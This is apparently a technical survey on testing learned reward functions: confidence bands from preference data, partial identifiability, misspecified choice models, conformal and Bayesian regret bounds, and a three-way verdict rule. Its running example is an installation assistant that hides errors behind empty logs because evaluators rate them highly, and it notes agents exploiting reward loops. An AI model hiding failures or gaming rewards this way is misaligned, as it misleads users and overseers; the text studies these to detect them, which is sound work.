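When people are still finding out what they like, their early choices may not match their preferences. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* examines what an observer can infer from the choices of such a person, for example someone exploring film genres. The observer sees every choice but not how much the person enjoyed it.

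The weaker of the paper's two assumptions is that the person's average regret per choice shrinks towards zero. Under this assumption, an observer who always predicts that the person's latest choice is the best one does almost as well as the person. If enjoyment is measured from 0 to 1, the observer's total loss is at most 1 point more than the limit on the person's total regret. But the observer may never learn anything about the other options. Someone who always picks thrillers may enjoy all genres equally or dislike everything else, and the paper proves that no method can rule out errors about the options the person doesn't choose.

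The second assumption is that the person's estimates of their own enjoyment gradually become accurate, and that they choose better options more often without always choosing the best. The observer can then use the choice frequencies to work out how much more the person enjoys one option than another. If someone eventually chooses thrillers 60% of the time, comedies 30% and documentaries 10%, then under the usual choice model thrillers score ln(60/30), or about 0.7 points, above comedies, and comedies score ln(30/10), or about 1.1 points, above documentaries. This works only if the observer knows how reliably the person's choices follow their enjoyment. The error bound is also weaker if the person rarely chooses some options.

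A person who makes occasional mistakes can therefore reveal more about their preferences than one who makes none. This matters whenever the learned reward is needed for more than finding the person's favourite option.

### From the belief model to the best policy

A tester can combine the results on comparisons into the following check, which needs no feedback until the third step. The first two steps apply Lang and colleagues' theorem directly, and the remaining steps are a synthesis.

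1. Write down the belief model. List the courses of events and the views they produce, and estimate from separate evidence what evaluators believe when they see each view. If the list is too long, use features instead.

2. Compute the ambiguity. Find all changes to the rewards for which BΓ gives zero, which standard linear algebra software can do, and convert them into changes in the returns with Γ. Those that become zero are harmless. If nothing else remains, the ambiguity is zero, but changes that almost disappear still deserve attention, because small errors in B can have large effects there.

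3. Test whether the ambiguity changes the best policy. Start from any return function that fits the feedback, add multiples of the changes found in the second step, and see which policy is best each time. In the installation example, the tester might start from (2, 2, 0), where hiding errors beats honesty by 1 point. Each time (1, −4, 0) is added, this lead shrinks by 2, so honesty is better if a clean install is worth more than 2.5 and hiding is better if it is worth less. The feedback cannot settle which policy is best.

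4. If the best policy changes, look for information that excludes some of the candidates. Suppose users who know what happened say that they prefer a visible error to a silent failure. A silent failure is then worth less than 0, a clean install must be worth more than 2.5, and honesty is the best of the three policies. The exact cost of a silent failure is still unknown, but the choice no longer depends on it.

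5. Repeat the check with other plausible beliefs. If an empty log still looks worth 2 and a silent failure is worth less than 0, a clean install must be worth more than 2, however large a share of empty logs the user distrusts. Honesty therefore remains the best of the three policies even if the estimate of 20% was wrong.

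## Building a tolerance band from limited data

The results on ambiguity assumed unlimited comparisons. With a limited number, even the apparent difference between two views is uncertain. Suppose 100 evaluators each compare the installation assistant's empty log with its error message, and 88 prefer the empty log. The Bradley–Terry estimate of the difference in return is ln(88/12), or about 2.0. Its standard error, which measures how much the estimate would vary from one group of evaluators to another, is roughly

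√(1/88 + 1/12) ≈ 0.31.

A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, from about 1.4 to 2.6. If the tester repeated the survey many times, about 95% of the intervals would contain the real difference. This assumes the choice model is right and the answers are independent, so 100 answers from only ten people would usually require a wider interval. With 400 answers and the same 88% majority, the half-width falls from about 0.6 to 0.3.

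The interval concerns how much the empty log looks worth, not what happened behind it. With the user's 80–20 belief and a visible error set to 0, as before, the 100 answers imply only that

1.4 ≤ 0.8 × (clean install) + 0.2 × (silent failure) ≤ 2.6.

On a graph with one axis for each outcome, the returns that satisfy this condition form a strip. More answers make the strip narrower, but it still extends forever in both directions. The true returns of 5 and −10 lie on its centre line, and so do returns of 1 and 6, which would lead to sabotage.

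The tolerance band is the set of all rewards that the evidence leaves plausible, so here it includes the whole strip. The tester chooses the tolerance for regret, but the band's size depends on the evidence and assumptions. Only outside information can limit the strip's length. If every outcome is worth between −20 and 20 points, the centre line runs from a clean install worth 7.5 and a silent failure worth −20 to a clean install worth −2.5 and a silent failure worth 20. Hiding errors scores 10 points less than honesty at the first end and 10 points more at the second.

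### The confidence ellipsoid

A reward usually has more than one unknown number. A linear reward gives a weight to each feature of a recording, such as the number of plates delivered or broken. If x lists the differences between two recordings' features and w lists the weights, the difference in return is x·w, the sum of the feature differences, each multiplied by its weight. Fitting the Bradley–Terry model to all the answers gives estimated weights ŵ.

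How precise they are depends on the matrix

H = sum over all comparisons of p(1 − p) x xᵀ,

where p is the predicted probability that the evaluator picks the first recording. With enough data, the 95% confidence ellipsoid consists of all weights w for which

(w − ŵ)ᵀ H (w − ŵ) ≤ c.

The constant c is 3.84 for one weight, 5.99 for two and 18.3 for ten. With one weight, the ellipsoid is the ordinary interval. Because the ellipsoid has to cover all the weights at once, it extends about 1.25 times as far in each direction as separate intervals would for two weights, and about 2.2 times as far for ten.

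Suppose the evaluators see the whole kitchen, and a delivered plate is worth 1 and a broken one −5. The engineers collect 400 comparisons, each between two evenings that have no breakages and differ by one delivered plate. The 95% interval for the weight of a delivered plate is then about 0.8 to 1.2. Another 400 such comparisons would narrow it to about 0.84 to 1.16. Neither set provides any information about broken plates, so the ellipsoid becomes a strip that is unbounded in that direction.

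Suppose the engineers instead add 20 comparisons in which one evening has five more deliveries and one more breakage than the other. The two evenings are equally good, so the answers split evenly, and the interval for a broken plate becomes about −6.4 to −3.6. Even 400 comparisons of the wrong kind can't narrow it this much. The ellipsoid is also tilted, because if a delivered plate is worth slightly more than the estimate, a broken one must be correspondingly worse for those evenings to remain equal.

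Comparisons that divide evaluators most evenly carry the most information, because p(1 − p) is 0.25 when answers split evenly but 0.007 when 99.3% of people agree. If all 100 evaluators had preferred the empty log, the best-fitting difference would be infinite, and the answers would support only a lower limit of about 3.5 at 95% confidence. Many methods therefore restrict the size of the weights. This bounds the ellipsoid in directions that the data do not cover, but those bounds come from an assumption, and the tester should report them as such.

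### When the learner has to infer hidden states

The ellipsoid assumes that the engineers know each recording's features. If a chatbot has to guess its user's mood, the features themselves contain errors. The learner that Zolnouri and Cayci study calculates probabilities for such hidden states from its fitted model, and then fits a linear reward to the expected features. Leaving out constants and logarithms, their bound is

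weighted error ≲ √d / (ρ√N) + TFe / √ζ + M√ζ.

The error on the left counts more in directions that the comparisons cover well. The right-hand side has three parts:

- Sampling error depends on the number of comparisons N and the number of weights d. The factor ρ is small if returns can differ so much that answers become nearly unanimous.
- Model mismatch depends on e, the average error in the hidden-state probabilities, as well as on the number of steps T and the largest possible size of the features F.
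- Regularisation bias comes from ζ, a small number that the analysis adds to the error measure in every direction so that it still works where there are no data. M is the largest permitted size of the weights.

More comparisons reduce only the sampling error. With the value of ζ that the theorem prescribes, the other two parts shrink with the square root of e, so halving them requires hidden-state probabilities about four times as accurate. The sampling error becomes as small as the other parts once N is on the order of 1/e, times constants that depend on the problem. Beyond that point, the engineers gain more from improving the model of hidden states than from collecting more comparisons.

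The errors in the probabilities could also build up from step to step. Zolnouri and Cayci rule this out with a mixing condition,

α = (1 − κ_P)(4 − 3κ_Φ) < 1.

Here κ_P measures how little the next hidden state depends on the current one. It is the smallest overlap between the next-state distributions for any two current states and the same action. Similarly, κ_Φ is the smallest overlap between the observation distributions for any two hidden states. Both range from 0 for no overlap to 1 for identical distributions. If α is below 1, the expected error in the probabilities is at most 1/(1 − α) times the error that the model adds in one step. This limit is twice the one-step error when α = 0.5 and ten times when α = 0.9.

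The condition is hard to meet. Suppose a user in a good mood has a 90% chance of still being in one at the next message, and a user in a bad mood has a 10% chance of switching to a good one. The overlap, κ_P, is 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2, so κ_Φ would have to exceed 0.92, which means messages would have to reveal almost nothing about mood. If a failed installation stays failed and a working one keeps working, κ_P is 0 and the condition can't hold. Zolnouri and Cayci accept that the condition can be too cautious when states change slowly or almost predictably. A learner may do well without meeting it, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that.

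They tested each stage separately on synthetic data. In the first experiment, they took models with 20 hidden states and compared the probabilities from the correct model with those from a slightly wrong one. Over 25 steps, the gap grew and then levelled off, at a higher level for larger α. It was roughly proportional to the error in the model. In the second experiment, they used 25,000 incomplete recordings to set up the algorithm and another 80,000 to learn the model. After 20 rounds, the median error had dropped to 42% of its starting value, compared with 29% for an idealised version with practically unlimited data. This result illustrates a favourable case, because they had screened the five models for good behaviour and all five had an α of about 0.5.

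The third experiment fitted five reward weights to between 10 and 50,000 comparisons, adding errors of a chosen size to the features instead of running the hidden-state model. More comparisons reduced the error in the weights, and larger feature errors generally increased it, as the theorem predicts. But the bound was far too loose to serve as a tolerance band. With the experiment's settings and the smallest feature error (e = 0.05), the bound's terms for model mismatch and regularisation bias alone add up to about 8, however many comparisons there are, while the limits on features and weights already keep the weighted error below about 4.4.

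A related result bounds the error in the value of the policy that produced the data, but it has the same weakness: the limit on the weights alone always gives a bound at least as tight. The decomposition is therefore more useful for deciding which source of error to reduce than for calculating the width of a band. It also assumes that people's choices follow the returns expected under the correct hidden-state probabilities, which excludes evaluators who misread an empty log.

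### Inner and outer sets for demonstrations

Demonstrations don't show what would have happened if the expert had acted differently, which a tester has to know to decide whether a reward explains the expert's behaviour. In *Offline Inverse RL*, Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024) study what can be learned from a fixed dataset when nobody can run further trials. They start from the feasible set, which here contains all rewards that make the expert's policy optimal. Calculating this set requires knowing the outcomes of every action, including actions that never occur in the data.

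Lazzati and colleagues consider every full model of the environment that is consistent with the data. They define an inner set of rewards that make the expert optimal under all of these models, and an outer set of rewards that do so under at least one. The real feasible set lies between the two. They prove that no method can guarantee a larger inner set or a smaller outer set from the same kind of data, even with an unlimited amount of it.

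Suppose an expert clears a table by carrying one plate per trip, which always works. The data also include people who leave plates where they are, but no one who carries two at once. For a single trip, a reward of 1 for carrying one plate and 0 for anything else makes the expert optimal whatever happens to a pair of plates, so it belongs to the inner set. A reward of 1 for leaving plates on the table makes the expert suboptimal under every completion, so it lies outside both sets. The household's true reward is 1 for a delivered plate and −5 for a broken one, and whether it makes the expert optimal depends on how often a pair falls. If a pair falls with probability q and both plates then break, carrying two is worth 2(1 − q) − 10q = 2 − 12q on average. Carrying one plate is worth 1, so it is best only if q is at least 1/12. The true reward is therefore in the outer set but not the inner one.

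For this reason, the outer set should serve as the tolerance band. If the expert is optimal, the outer set is guaranteed to contain the true reward. A reward in the inner set is certain to explain the demonstrations, but it may still be a poor training target. For example, a reward of zero everywhere is in the inner set.

Limited data add uncertainty about the outcomes that people did try. The PIRLO algorithm of Lazzati and colleagues accounts for this by considering all environment models within a confidence region around the observed frequencies. It puts a reward in the estimated inner set only if the reward belongs there under every model in the region, and in the estimated outer set if it belongs there under at least one. The feasible set therefore still lies between the two estimated sets with a chosen probability. An empty inner set and an outer set containing every reward would also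 meet this condition, so Lazzati and colleagues prove that the estimates approach the best possible sets as data accumulate. This adds a term to the number of recordings that their proof requires. The term grows with the sixth power of the number of steps, so doubling the length of a task multiplies the term by 64.

Data from the expert alone are much less useful, because every reward function in the inner set then gives the expert's action at least as much immediate reward as any alternative in the same situation. If the expert first fetches a tray, which is tiresome but saves trips later, no reward function in the inner set can give fetching the tray less immediate reward than carrying a plate straight away. Learning then comes close to copying the expert's actions. Lazzati and colleagues show that knowing the outcome of an alternative action removes this restriction for that action, if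 the outcome differs from that of the expert's action.

These sets apply to demonstrations, but a tester can treat comparisons in a similar way. If the share of clean installs that users associate with an empty log could be anywhere between 70% and 90%, the band should include every reward that fits the answers for at least one share in that range. Assuming exactly 80% without evidence could exclude rewards that fit the answers only at other shares.

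### Conformal intervals

Conformal prediction builds intervals without assuming a particular distribution of errors. Suppose a reward model predicts the ratings that people give to answers, and the tester sets aside 99 rated answers not used in training. The tester calculates how far each prediction is from the actual rating and sorts the 99 errors from smallest to largest. If the 95th error is 0.8, the interval for a new answer is the prediction plus or minus 0.8. This interval will contain the new rating with a probability of at least 95%, because the new error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100 when sorted with the other 99.

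*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) varies the interval's width from answer to answer. Its reward model predicts quantiles, which divide the range of likely ratings into parts of equal probability. The interval joins neighbouring parts, and the set-aside ratings determine how many. Answers that are hard to judge get wider intervals, and their scores then have less influence on training.

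The guarantee requires the new answer and the set-aside ones to be exchangeable, meaning their order carries no information. A new answer from the same source meets this condition. During training, however, the language model starts to write answers unlike those in the set-aside data. Pan and colleagues give this shift as a reason to measure uncertainty, but it also undermines the guarantee.

Even with exchangeable answers, coverage is marginal, meaning it holds only on average. Intervals that contain the rating every time for 90% of questions and half the time for the other 10% have 95% coverage. An agent that seeks high scores may concentrate on that 10%. Pan and colleagues prove that their intervals approach the right coverage for almost every answer, but only as the set-aside data grow without limit and the predicted quantiles become accurate, and only if each answer's ratings cluster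 around a single peak.

A more basic problem is that the intervals cover labels, not the true reward. If 95% of users' ratings for an empty log lie between 1.5 and 2.5 points, a correct conformal interval contains neither the true reward for a clean install (5 points) nor that for a silent failure (−10 points).

*LatentCP-DPO* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach from labels to the reward differences behind them. It first uses held-out comparisons to build a set of plausible answers for each new pair, which omits the real answer with probability at most γ. It then keeps every reward difference for which the choice model gives the plausible answers a combined probability of at least 1 − γ/α, where α is larger than γ. The resulting set omits the true difference with probability at most α. Whenever it does, the real answer has a chance above γ/α of falling outside the plausible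 set, so if this happened for more than a share α of pairs, the plausible sets would omit the real answer with probability above γ, contradicting the first step.

With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.02, the threshold is 0.8. If the only plausible answer is that people prefer the empty log, the method keeps all differences above ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.4. If both answers are plausible, it keeps every difference. A single pair therefore gives at most a lower or an upper limit on the difference. When 12% of people disagree with the majority on a typical pair, a set that has to contain 98% of answers will usually include both, so the pair gives no limit. Liu and colleagues mainly use these sets to make training more cautious. In one test, the resulting language model predicted preferences with 66.6% accuracy, compared with 66.5% for ordinary training, though the sets needed to cover people's rankings became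 slightly smaller.

Their coverage theorem also shows what happens if the choice model is wrong. Let Δ be the average gap between the real probabilities of the answers and those that the model would predict from the true rewards. The probability of missing the true difference can then be as high as

α × (1 + Δ/γ).

In the example, a gap of two percentage points doubles the limit from 10% to 20%, and a gap of 18 points removes the guarantee. For the installation log, the gap Δ is about 50 points if half of the empty logs hide failures. The standard model, applied to what really happened, predicts that 99.3% of people prefer a clean install to a visible error and almost nobody prefers a silent failure to one, but 88% prefer the empty log in both cases.

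### When the choice model is wrong

The main reason a band misses the true value is a wrong choice model, because more data narrow the band without correcting its position. The table shows the 95% interval for the empty log's advantage when 88% of evaluators prefer it. One column uses the standard Bradley–Terry model, and the other assumes, as Christiano and colleagues did, that people answer at random 10% of the time.

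| Number of answers | Standard model | 10% random answers |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.4 to 2.6 | 1.6 to 3.8 |
| 400 | 1.7 to 2.3 | 2.0 to 3.0 |
| 10,000 | 1.93 to 2.05 | 2.38 to 2.57 |

With 100 answers, the intervals mostly overlap, and choosing the wrong model may do little harm. With 10,000, they don't overlap, so at least one of them excludes the true value. We can't tell which from the answers to this one comparison, because both models reproduce the 88% exactly.

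Skalse and Abate have analysed how a wrong model of the demonstrator affects the reward learned from demonstrations. They call an assumed model of behaviour ε-robust to another model if a learner that assumes the first always ends up within a STARC distance ε of the true reward when the demonstrator follows the second. The definition also requires that the learner would be within ε if its model were right, and that it never encounters behaviour that is impossible under its model. For the three usual models of demonstrators, they conclude that very mild errors in the model, including errors in parameters such as the discount factor, can lead to very large errors in the learned reward.

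For example, suppose a demonstrator choosing between two actions picks A 51% of the time and B 49%, which under the Boltzmann model means that A is worth 0.04 more. If a habit outside the model shifts these frequencies by two percentage points, to 49% and 51%, the learner concludes that B is worth 0.04 more. The two rewards rank the actions in opposite orders, so their STARC distance is 1, although the regret is only 0.04. A tester who allows an absolute regret of 0.5 would accept the learned reward, but one who uses normalised regret, which is 1 here, would reject it.

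Their results do not automatically carry over to comparisons, which depend on what people judge when they watch two clips. The usual model assumes that people add up the rewards within each clip. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, argue that people often judge the quality of the decisions instead. In their example, one clip shows a car speeding towards a brick wall but ends before the crash. In the other, a car escapes an imminent crash with only a scrape. Only the second clip contains a penalty, so the usual model predicts that people prefer the first.

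Knox and colleagues propose a model based on the regret of each clip. If actions have predictable outcomes, this is

regret of a clip = V\*(start) − [rewards in the clip + V\*(end)],

where V\* is the highest return still possible from a state. The car that is about to crash has lost most of its V\*, so its clip has a high regret. Their model puts the difference in regret into the logistic function in place of the difference in return. In a task that costs 1 point per step, for example, two steps towards the goal and two steps away from it both have a return of −2, so the usual model predicts an even split. Their regrets are 0 and 4, and the new model predicts that 98% of people prefer the steps towards the goal.

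In a grid world with human evaluators, the regret model predicted people's choices better than the return model did, and the rewards learned with it led to policies that matched people's interests better. Knox and colleagues also prove that unlimited comparisons generated by regret are always enough to determine a reward with the correct optimal policies. Comparisons generated by return may not be enough, for example if each clip shows only a single step. However, the regret model assumes that evaluators can recognise good decisions, and a person who knows little about the task may judge by results instead.

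According to the follow-up by Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*, the usual method learns the optimal advantage if people's choices actually depend on regret. The optimal advantage measures how much an action lowers the best achievable return. In the task above, every step has a true reward of −1, but the advantage is 0 for a step towards the goal and −2 for a step away. As comparisons accumulate, the tolerance band shrinks around a difference of 2 between the two kinds of step, even though their true rewards are equal.

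The exact advantage differs from the true reward only by potential shaping and S′-redistribution, so every policy has the same regret under both. A tolerance band around the advantage can therefore lead to the right verdict in the environment where people made their judgements. It may fail in another environment, because the advantage depends on what actions lead to, which can differ between environments.

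Estimation errors are more dangerous. Under the exact advantage, the best action in every state scores 0, so an agent can never gain by repeating a loop. If errors give a loop a total of 0.1, an agent that does not discount later rewards can collect 0.1 repeatedly without finishing the task. Knox and colleagues find that the harm depends on the highest total any loop can earn. They recommend choosing the action with the highest estimated advantage in each state instead of training on the estimates as if they were rewards.

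A tester can remove part of this uncertainty by choosing which recordings to compare. When actions have predictable outcomes, the return and regret models make identical predictions for two recordings that start in the same state and run to the end of the task. If the tester has to use short clips, they can fit each plausible choice model separately and include all the resulting rewards in the band. For the empty log with 10,000 answers, this gives a range from 1.93 to 2.57, about five times as wide as the interval from the standard model alone.

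## Deciding between acceptable, suboptimal and undecided

Once the tester has a tolerance and a tolerance band, the verdict is a matter of calculation. The tester finds the policy that is best under the learned reward and computes its regret under every reward in the band, treating each one in turn as the true reward. This gives a range of regrets:

- If the largest regret is within the tolerance, the learned reward is acceptable.
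- If the smallest regret is above the tolerance, the learned reward is suboptimal.
- Otherwise, the verdict is undecided.

If several policies tie for best under the learned reward, the tester should use whichever has the highest regret each time.

If the true reward is in the band, a verdict of "acceptable" or "suboptimal" cannot be wrong. A method whose bands contain the true reward 95% of the time therefore gives a wrong verdict of either kind at most 5% of the time in total. This guarantee no longer holds if the choice model or belief model used to build the band is wrong.

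A learned reward that fits the feedback is usually in the band. When it is, its best policy has zero regret under that reward, so the smallest regret across the band is zero and the verdict can only be acceptable or undecided. To show that a learned reward is suboptimal, the tester needs evidence that excludes it from the band, which usually means information that was not used to fit it.

The three-way rule is a synthesis, not an established procedure. Related tests often have only two outcomes, and they assess how well a reward explains an expert's demonstrations. *Reward Compatibility* (Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli, 2025) measures this by the expert's regret under that reward. It proves that using this scale instead of a yes-or-no condition makes learning efficient in some very large environments where the full set of compatible rewards cannot be estimated efficiently. CATY-IRL, an algorithm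 from *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?* (2024), classifies a reward by comparing an estimate of this regret with a threshold. In one case the paper describes, a reward can pass even if the expert's true regret under it is as high as 2ε, where ε is the accuracy of the estimate. A third verdict would keep such borderline cases separate. Compatibility helps to decide which rewards belong in the band, but it doesn't show which ones are safe to train on.

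### The rule applied to the installation log

Suppose the installation assistant can follow only the honest policy or the hiding policy, and half of all installations run into an error, as before. Every outcome is worth between −10 and 10 points, a visible error is worth 0, and the tolerance is 1. Comparisons have shown that an empty log looks worth 2 points to a user who takes it to mean an 80% chance of a clean install. The band therefore contains all returns within these limits for which

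0.8 × (clean install) + 0.2 × (silent failure) = 2.

The table shows four of them.

| Clean install | Silent failure | Honest policy | Hiding policy | Regret of honesty | Regret of hiding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | −10 | 2.5 | −2.5 | 0 | 5 |
| 3.5 | −4 | 1.75 | −0.25 | 0 | 2 |
| 2.5 | 0 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 0 |

The two policies differ only when something goes wrong, so hiding gains or loses half the value of a silent failure compared to honesty. Under the learned reward (2, 2, 0), hiding scores 2 and honesty scores 1, so optimizing it leads to hiding. The regret of hiding ranges from 0 to 5, so the verdict is undecided. A learned reward that leads to honesty gets the same verdict, because its regret also ranges from 0 to 5.

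Suppose a full-information check shows that a silent failure is worth at most −4. Only the first two rows and the returns between them remain in the band. The regret of hiding now ranges from 2 to 5, so (2, 2, 0) is suboptimal. A learned reward that leads to the honest policy has a regret of 0 under every remaining return, so it is acceptable.

Sampling error makes no difference here. With 100 answers, the empty log's apparent value could be anywhere from 1.4 to 2.6, but a silent failure could still be worth anything from −10 to 10. The regret of hiding therefore ranges from 0 to 5, as it does with unlimited answers. The assumed limits on the returns matter much more. A tester who assumed that no outcome could be worse than −2 would conclude that hiding never loses more than 1 point and accept it, although its regret under the true returns is 5. Such limits need as much justification as the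 rest of the evidence.

With more than two policies, the tester can compare the chosen policy with each alternative and find the reward in the band that most favours the alternative. If returns are weighted sums of features and linear conditions on the weights define the band, each search is a linear program, which ordinary software can solve exactly.

In large environments there are too many policies for this, and the tester may have to sample rewards from the band. A sample can miss the extremes, so it cannot by itself prove that the learned reward is acceptable or suboptimal. But two sampled rewards are enough to prove that the verdict is undecided, if the regret exceeds the tolerance under one and is within it under the other.

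### The loss that remains after the best choice

An undecided verdict can mean either that the feedback is too uninformative for any policy to pass, or that a policy other than the one tested could pass with the same feedback. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) provides a way to tell these cases apart.

They treat each piece of feedback as a condition that the true reward must satisfy. For example, if a person prefers one recording to another, the true return of the first must be at least as high as that of the second. The rewards that satisfy all the conditions form the feasible set. They then describe each use of the reward by the options available and how much each option would lose if a given reward were the true one.

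| Use | What to choose | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Training an agent for a given environment | A policy | Its regret in that environment |
| Imitating someone | A policy | The difference between its expected return and theirs |
| Measuring how much better one policy is than another | A number | The error in that number |
| Learning the reward for its own sake | A reward | Its distance from the true reward |

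According to Lazzati and Metelli, most existing methods take any reward that fits the feedback and act as if it were the true one, without estimating how much this could lose. They propose a minimax choice instead, which is the option whose largest possible loss is smallest. They call the loss that remains the uninformativeness of the feedback for that use:

uninformativeness = minimum over all options of (maximum loss under any reward in the feasible set).

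In the installation example, hiding and honesty could each lose up to 5 points. An assistant that tosses a coin to choose between them could lose at most 2.5, whatever a silent failure is worth, and no other mixture has a lower maximum loss. The uninformativeness for choosing a policy is therefore 2.5. No policy can pass on this evidence if the tolerance is 1. If the tolerance is 3, the coin toss would pass, although hiding and honesty would both remain undecided. After the full-information check, honesty can't lose anything, so the uninformativeness is 0.

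This framework refines the condition from Skalse and colleagues that every reward consistent with the feedback must lead to the same output. For example, an agent might have three actions and a feasible set of two rewards, (1, 0, 0) and (0.9, 1, 0). The rewards have different best actions, so the condition fails. But the first action loses at most 0.1, which may be within the tolerance. The best mixture takes the first action about 91% of the time and the second otherwise, and loses at most about 0.09. Lazzati and Metelli suggest an equal mixture of the first two actions would also be better than the first action alone, but this seems to be a mistake, because that mixture loses 0.5 under the first reward.

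The safest reward to train on may not fit the feedback. Suppose the feasible set contains only two rewards, which give three actions the values (1, 0, 0.5) and (0, 1, 0.5). An agent that picks either of the first two actions could lose 1 point. The third action loses 0.5 under both rewards, but an agent trained on either one would not pick it. A tester should therefore not reject a learned reward just because it contradicts the feedback, and should instead judge it by how well its best policy does under the rewards that fit.

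### Rob-ReL

How hard it is to find the minimax choice depends on the feedback and what the reward is used for. Lazzati and Metelli's algorithm, Rob-ReL (Robustness for Reward Learning), covers one family of problems, estimating how much better one given policy is than another. It accepts any combination of comparisons of recordings, comparisons of whole policies, and demonstrations from experts whose regret is below a known limit.

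Rob-ReL searches the feasible set of rewards for the smallest difference, m, and the largest difference, M, between the two policies. Its estimate is the midpoint, (M + m)/2, and the uninformativeness is half the distance between m and M, (M − m)/2. Both searches are convex problems, so a step-by-step search can't get stuck at a solution that is only locally best.

The algorithm has to estimate the policies and environments from recordings. Lazzati and Metelli prove that, with a chosen probability, estimating them adds at most ε to the error that the uninformativeness allows. The number of recordings their proof requires grows with 1/ε² and with the fifth power of the number of steps. The proof also assumes that at least one reward satisfies all the feedback by some margin.

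If there are only two policies, m and M are enough to apply the three-way rule. In the installation example, honesty's advantage over hiding lies between −5 and 5 before the full-information check and between 2 and 5 afterwards. The method would then estimate an advantage of 3.5 points, with an uninformativeness of 1.5. This exceeds the tolerance of 1 even though honesty is already known to be better, because measuring the size of an advantage takes more information than finding out which policy is better. Rob-ReL does not currently handle belief models, but Lazzati and Metelli note that it extends to other feedback that keeps the problem convex, as the equation for the empty log does.

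A simulated three-lane road illustrates the method. Some places on the road contain a ball, a square or a triangle, which a simulated person, Alice, values at 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2. The algorithm received one demonstration, two comparisons of policies and three comparisons of recordings, and had to estimate how much Alice prefers always steering right to always steering left over five steps. The correct answer was 0.39.

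The feasible set allowed any difference from −0.62 to 1.02. Rob-ReL estimated 0.2 with an uninformativeness of 0.82, and its actual error of 0.19 was well within that limit. A method that picked an arbitrary reward from the feasible set could have been wrong by up to 1.64.

The range includes zero, so six pieces of feedback were not enough to determine which policy Alice prefers. If these were the only two policies, always steering right could have a regret of up to 0.62. A learned reward function that led to this policy would be classed as undecided with a tolerance of 0.5 and acceptable with a tolerance of 0.7. The experiment is only a proof of concept because it used the exact policies and environment models, and so did not test how well the algorithm works with limited recordings.

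### Bayesian bounds on the loss

A worst-case test gives an unlikely reward as much influence as a likely one. A Bayesian tester instead assigns probabilities to rewards. They start with a prior, their beliefs before seeing the feedback, and update it to a posterior, which raises the probability of rewards that explain the feedback well. *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Niekum, 2017) uses the posterior to put an upper bound on a policy's regret when the only evidence is a set of demonstrations.

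Their choice model assumes that a demonstrator picks each action with a probability proportional to e^(cQ), where Q is the best return still achievable after that action and c measures how reliably the demonstrator acts well. The reward is a weighted sum of known features, and the sizes of the weights add up to 1, which fixes the scale of the regret. The method has three steps:

1. Draw many rewards from the posterior.
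2. For each reward, compute the regret of the policy under test.
3. Sort the regrets and take a high quantile, such as the 95% quantile, which the regret exceeds with a posterior probability of only 5%.

A limited number of draws gives only an estimate of the quantile, so Brown and Niekum move a little further up the sorted list. With N draws, the 95% confidence bound on the α quantile is the regret at position

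Nα + 1.645 × √(Nα(1 − α)) − 0.5, rounded up.

For 1,000 draws and α = 0.95, this is position 961 instead of 950. The 95% quantile reflects uncertainty about what the demonstrator wants, while the 95% confidence level covers only the error from the limited number of draws, which taking more draws can reduce.

Brown and Niekum compared their bound with an older one by Syed and Schapire on 200 random navigation tasks. The older bound holds for any reward but makes much less use of the demonstrations.

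| Number of demonstrations | Posterior bound (95% quantile) | Older bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.94 | 142.59 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 63.77 |
| 9 | 0.13 | 47.53 |

The posterior bound was correct in 98% of the tasks. The older bound would need 23,146 demonstrations to reach 0.94. The true rewards in these tasks were drawn at random from the range of the uniform prior, so the results do not show how the posterior bound performs when the prior is wrong.

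A second experiment used a driving simulator and a single demonstration of safe driving. The other bound in this table is a worst case over all possible weights and depends only on how often a policy and the demonstration encounter each feature, such as a lane or a collision.

| Policy | Collisions | Worst-case bound | Posterior bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoids other cars and prefers the right lane | 0 | 5.51 | 0.85 |
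| Stays on the road but ignores other cars | 13.65 | 1.93 | 1.09 |
| Stays on the road and tries to hit other cars | 42.75 | 4.11 | 2.44 |

The worst-case bound makes the safe policy look the most dangerous because that policy uses the lanes differently from the demonstrator, and the bound covers rewards that depend only on lane use. The demonstrator's behaviour makes such rewards unlikely, so the posterior gives them little weight. A carefully built tolerance band would also exclude many of them, so the comparison is not evidence against all worst-case methods.

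The posterior bound fails if the tester trusts the demonstrator too much. Brown and Niekum tested it with demonstrators who acted at random 20% of the time. With c between 1 and 10, the bounds were highly accurate and tighter than the worst-case bounds. With c = 50, which treats nearly every action as deliberate, the bounds were often lower than the true regret.

### When a robot has seen enough demonstrations

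Trinh, Chen and Brown (2024), in *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned this bound into a rule for when to stop collecting demonstrations. A set of demonstrations D is sufficient if

P(regret ≤ ε | D) ≥ α.

The regret here is normalised, but with a random policy in place of the worst one:

(best return − robot's return) / (best return − random policy's return).

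A value of 0 means the robot acts perfectly, and a value of 1 means it does no better than acting at random. Trinh and colleagues tested thresholds from 0.1 to 0.5 with α = 0.95. They considered any regret above half that of a random policy unreasonable.

After each demonstration, the robot updates the posterior, finds the best policy for the most probable reward and computes the 95% confidence bound on that policy's 95% quantile of regret. If the bound is within the threshold, the robot stops, which corresponds to the verdict "acceptable" in the three-way rule. Otherwise it asks for another demonstration, which corresponds to "undecided". The robot doesn't need the verdict "suboptimal", because it learns a new reward after every demonstration.

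Trinh and colleagues compared this test with two simpler stopping rules in a grid world, a driving task, a lunar landing task and a task with a pit of lava. Under the convergence rule, the robot stops when its policy has stayed the same for a set number of demonstrations. Under the validation rule, it sets aside every few demonstrations and stops when its policy matches all of those. They scored each rule by

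F1 = TP / (TP + (FP + FN)/2),

where TP counts the cases in which the robot rightly stopped, FP those in which it stopped although its regret was above the threshold, and FN those in which it continued although its regret was already low enough.

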